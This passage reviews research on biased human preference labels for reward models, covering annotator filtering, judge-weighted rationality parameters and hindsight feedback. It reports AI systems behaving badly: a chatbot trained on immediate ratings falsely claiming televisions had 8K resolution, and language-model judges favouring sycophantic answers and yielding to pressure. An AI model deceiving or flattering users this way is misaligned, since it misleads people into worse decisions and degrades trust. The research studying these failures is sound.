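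Inconsistent annotators therefore lean towards leniency as well as adding random noise, but this does not prove that the stricter labels are more accurate. Someone who rates every alarming request at 100 is perfectly consistent, so keeping the consistent annotators may partly mean keeping the harshest ones. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that this filtering produces a better reward model.

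Checking annotators for consistency is an especially poor way to detect the confirmation heuristic. An annotator who is convinced that antibiotics cure colds will prefer the answer that agrees with them however the question is worded, while one who is unsure may waver. Removing the unsure annotator would give the convinced one more influence. The researchers acknowledge that their tests similarly cannot detect people who understand a criterion such as "helpful" differently from others but apply it consistently.

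The tests could be more useful for detecting the affect heuristic if annotators judged the same two answers again some weeks later, with the tone of one answer changed but not its content. If an annotator's choice also changed, that would at least identify a comparison in which tone was decisive.

### The hypothesis about stressed annotators

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesise that stress makes annotators favour comforting answers, but this remains untested. They describe two possible sources of stress. Annotators might bring it from other work, such as checking violent content for the same contractor, or the prompts in the comparison task might describe abuse or self-harm. In the first case, an annotator's choices should depend on earlier assignments. In the second, they should change during a session as distressing prompts accumulate. A company that records who made each choice and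 when could check both, as long as it accounted for changes in topic and guidelines. If choices remained stable, the hypothesis would lose support.

Outside researchers rarely have such records, so Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit of finished models. It uses 200 prompts, split equally among traumatic experiences, loneliness, neutral requests, and borderline cases where a model might offer support or refuse. The audit measures features of at least five answers to each prompt, such as how early the model validates the user's feelings and how much it does so relative to suggesting other help. They reason that general training for friendliness would make all answers warmer, whereas stressed annotators would mainly increase validation in answers to distressed users.

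That pattern would be weak evidence of stress, because relaxed annotators probably also want more comfort in a reply to a grieving person than in a reply about train times. The authors accept that the audit cannot identify the cause. Their planned pilot study would compare three successive training stages of Tülu 3 8B, but GPT-4o, not human annotators, judged the new comparisons used for that model's preference training. The pilot can test whether the measurements are reliable, but not whether human stress affects preference data. A controlled experiment on annotators could test that, though it would have to avoid harming them.

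### A different rationality for each comparison

Horter and colleagues do not remove annotators or ask them for reasons. They keep every comparison but change how much the reward model learns from it. Their method uses the rationality parameter, written here as κ to distinguish it from the optimisation pressure β:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−κd))

Suppose an annotator chose answer A, which currently scores one point higher than answer B (d = 1). With κ = 1, the formula gives this choice a probability of 73%. With κ = 0.2, the probability is 55%, so the reward model treats the choice as nearly random.

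The lower κ also weakens the comparison's effect on training. A comparison pushes the two scores further apart with strength κ × (1 − P), where P is the probability of the annotator's choice. This strength is 0.27 for κ = 1 and 0.09 for κ = 0.2, so the doubtful comparison has about a third of the influence it would have at κ = 1.

To set κ, a language model acting as a judge estimates the probability b that the annotator's choice reflects a cognitive bias. Then

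κ = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − b)))

Here θ is the estimated chance of bias at which κ drops to one half, and k determines how sharply it drops. In the larger of their two experiments, Horter and colleagues used θ = 0.4 and k = 30. With these settings, a choice with a 30% estimated chance of bias has a κ of 0.95, and one with a 50% chance has a κ of 0.05. The value of 0.2 in the example corresponds to an estimate of about 45%.

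The estimate depends on the chosen answer as well as the question, because a careful annotator can answer a misleading question correctly. On a small set of questions, a model trained with these estimates was right 54.6% of the time. A model trained with estimates that depended only on the question was right 9.4% of the time, about the same as with a fixed κ.

Adjusting κ can make the reward model favor a minority's choice over the majority's. Suppose three annotators choose a biased answer and one chooses the correct answer. If κ is 1 for all of them, the best-fitting reward model scores the biased answer 1.10 points higher. If the judge assigns the three biased choices a κ of 0.2 and leaves the fourth at 1, the correct answer scores 0.74 points higher. The correct answer scores higher whenever the κ for the one correct choice is larger than the sum of the other three.

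The method depends on κ differing between comparisons. If the judge gave all four choices a κ of 0.2, the biased answer would be ahead by 5.5 points instead of 1.10, because a three-to-one majority among people who choose almost at random implies a very large difference in quality. Lowering κ for every comparison in a dataset would therefore not make the reward model more cautious.

### Results on simulated annotators

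Horter and colleagues tested the method on two collections of multiple-choice questions designed to provoke cognitive biases. After they left out stereotyping, the larger collection covered 29 biases. They reduced each question to two options, the correct answer and the one a biased person would choose, and simulated annotators who often chose the biased answer. They then trained a reward model and used it to train Mistral 7B. The table shows how often the trained Mistral model chose the correct answer on new questions from the larger collection.

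| Share of training labels that were biased | Fixed κ of 1 | Adjusted κ |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Three-quarters | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| Five-sixths | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Without this training, Mistral was right 42.4% of the time, compared with about 50% for random guessing between two options. With a fixed κ, the model chose the biased option almost every time, as the mathematics of optimisation would predict, even though a quarter of its labels were correct. With an adjusted κ, it did better than before training, although most of its labels were wrong. Its accuracy on TruthfulQA hardly changed.

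The evidence from the smaller collection is weaker. The adjusted model was right 49.2% of the time, compared with 9–10% for a fixed κ, but with only 21 test questions, its improvement over the untrained model was not statistically significant. The collection covers eight biases, including the gambler's fallacy and anchoring, but not the affect heuristic or confirmation bias.

### Who decides that a choice is biased

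In both collections, the biased option is always wrong, so a judge that can recognise it has in effect answered the question. The judge for the smaller collection, ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking, identified the biased option 98% of the time. A developer with such a judge could train on its answers and ignore the annotators. Horter and colleagues compared their method with fixed and random values of κ but not with this alternative, so it is unclear what the human labels contributed.

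For the larger collection, they used a smaller judge, Mistral 7B Instruct, and corrected it using 20 examples with known answers for each kind of bias. If the judge was usually wrong about a kind of bias, they reversed its verdicts. This brought its accuracy to 82.2%. For the 21 biases on which the judge was more than 85% accurate, the trained model improved by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed κ. For the four on which the judge was less than 55% accurate, the model improved by at most one point.

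The method thus relies on the judge, rather than the annotator, to recognize sycophancy, and the judge may do this poorly. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, language models preferred the sycophantic answer much more often than people did. Wu also tested 15 language models as judges. When told calmly that they had chosen the other answer, nine almost never accepted the false claim. But when the researcher called the other answer much better and suggested reconsidering, the median model gave in 91.4% of the time, among the 13 models for which this test worked as planned. A judge that favours agreement could flag the annotator who chose the curt correction about antibiotics and trust the one who chose the warm mistake.

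Horter and colleagues tested how well the method tolerates errors by adding random noise to the judge's estimates. Even when the judge's accuracy fell to 57%, the adjusted values of κ still favoured the correct labels on balance. However, the team only recalculated κ for this test and did not train new models. Random noise is also a milder problem than a judge that makes the same mistake whenever a user states a belief.

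Many choices, such as a preference for a comforting reply to a bereaved user, have no correct answer to compare with, and discounting them would replace the annotator's judgement with the language model's. Horter and colleagues acknowledge this risk of paternalism but say they only reinterpret choices where long-running psychological research has shown people to be less rational. That research shows that people in general are prone to a bias, but it doesn't establish that the bias produced a particular choice. The same choice could have come about by any of four routes, and the judge is given only the prompt, the answers and the label.

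### Feedback after the consequences are known

Another approach still relies on a person's judgment but asks for it later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that people who rate advice immediately have to predict how it will turn out, and that the advice can make those predictions too optimistic. In their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a language model simulates what happens after the user acts on the advice, and the evaluator gives feedback only after seeing the simulated outcome.

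Their main example is a shopping assistant. A customer needs a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and has to ask a chatbot which of three products has it. The researchers scored the real value of the customer's decision from −1 to 1. Buying a product without the feature scores −1, and buying nothing scores 0. A suitable purchase scores the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so the cheapest suitable product scores 1.

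Llama 3.1 70B, a large language model, played the customers and supplied the training feedback. When it rated the chatbot immediately, training raised satisfaction while the real value of the customers' decisions fell below zero. In one example, this chatbot falsely claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution, while the chatbot trained with hindsight correctly said that none of them did.

The researchers then tested two trained chatbots with 200 people. Participants rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement, and buyers could return the product.

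| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally satisfied with both chatbots until they knew the outcome. A developer relying on immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the chatbot that led to much better decisions. Similarly, OpenAI's A/B testers could see that users liked the GPT-4o update but not whether its advice was good.

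Hindsight feedback also avoids part of the dispute about who decides whether the customer's first reaction was biased, because the customer can revise it. The simulation can work without access to the chatbot's claims, so lying about the television cannot improve the simulated outcome. Liang and colleagues argue that this removes the incentive to deceive even if the simulation is sometimes wrong.

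The evidence that the type of feedback affects sycophancy is weak. On a separate test, the sycophancy score was 0.685 for the original model, 0.700 after training on immediate feedback and 0.667 after training with hindsight, but the researchers give no margin of error. The shopping task also suits training with hindsight unusually well, because each participant had a fixed requirement and soon learned whether the product met it. Liang and colleagues note that a simple simulation may not be enough when consequences take longer or have several causes.

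Colds usually clear up without treatment, so if the user with a cold takes antibiotics and recovers, the outcome will seem to confirm her belief in them, and she may rate the agreeable answer even higher. To correct her, the simulation would have to show that she would have recovered just as quickly without them, which requires the same medical knowledge that the judge needed. After a quarrel with a relative, there may be no later event that shows who was right.
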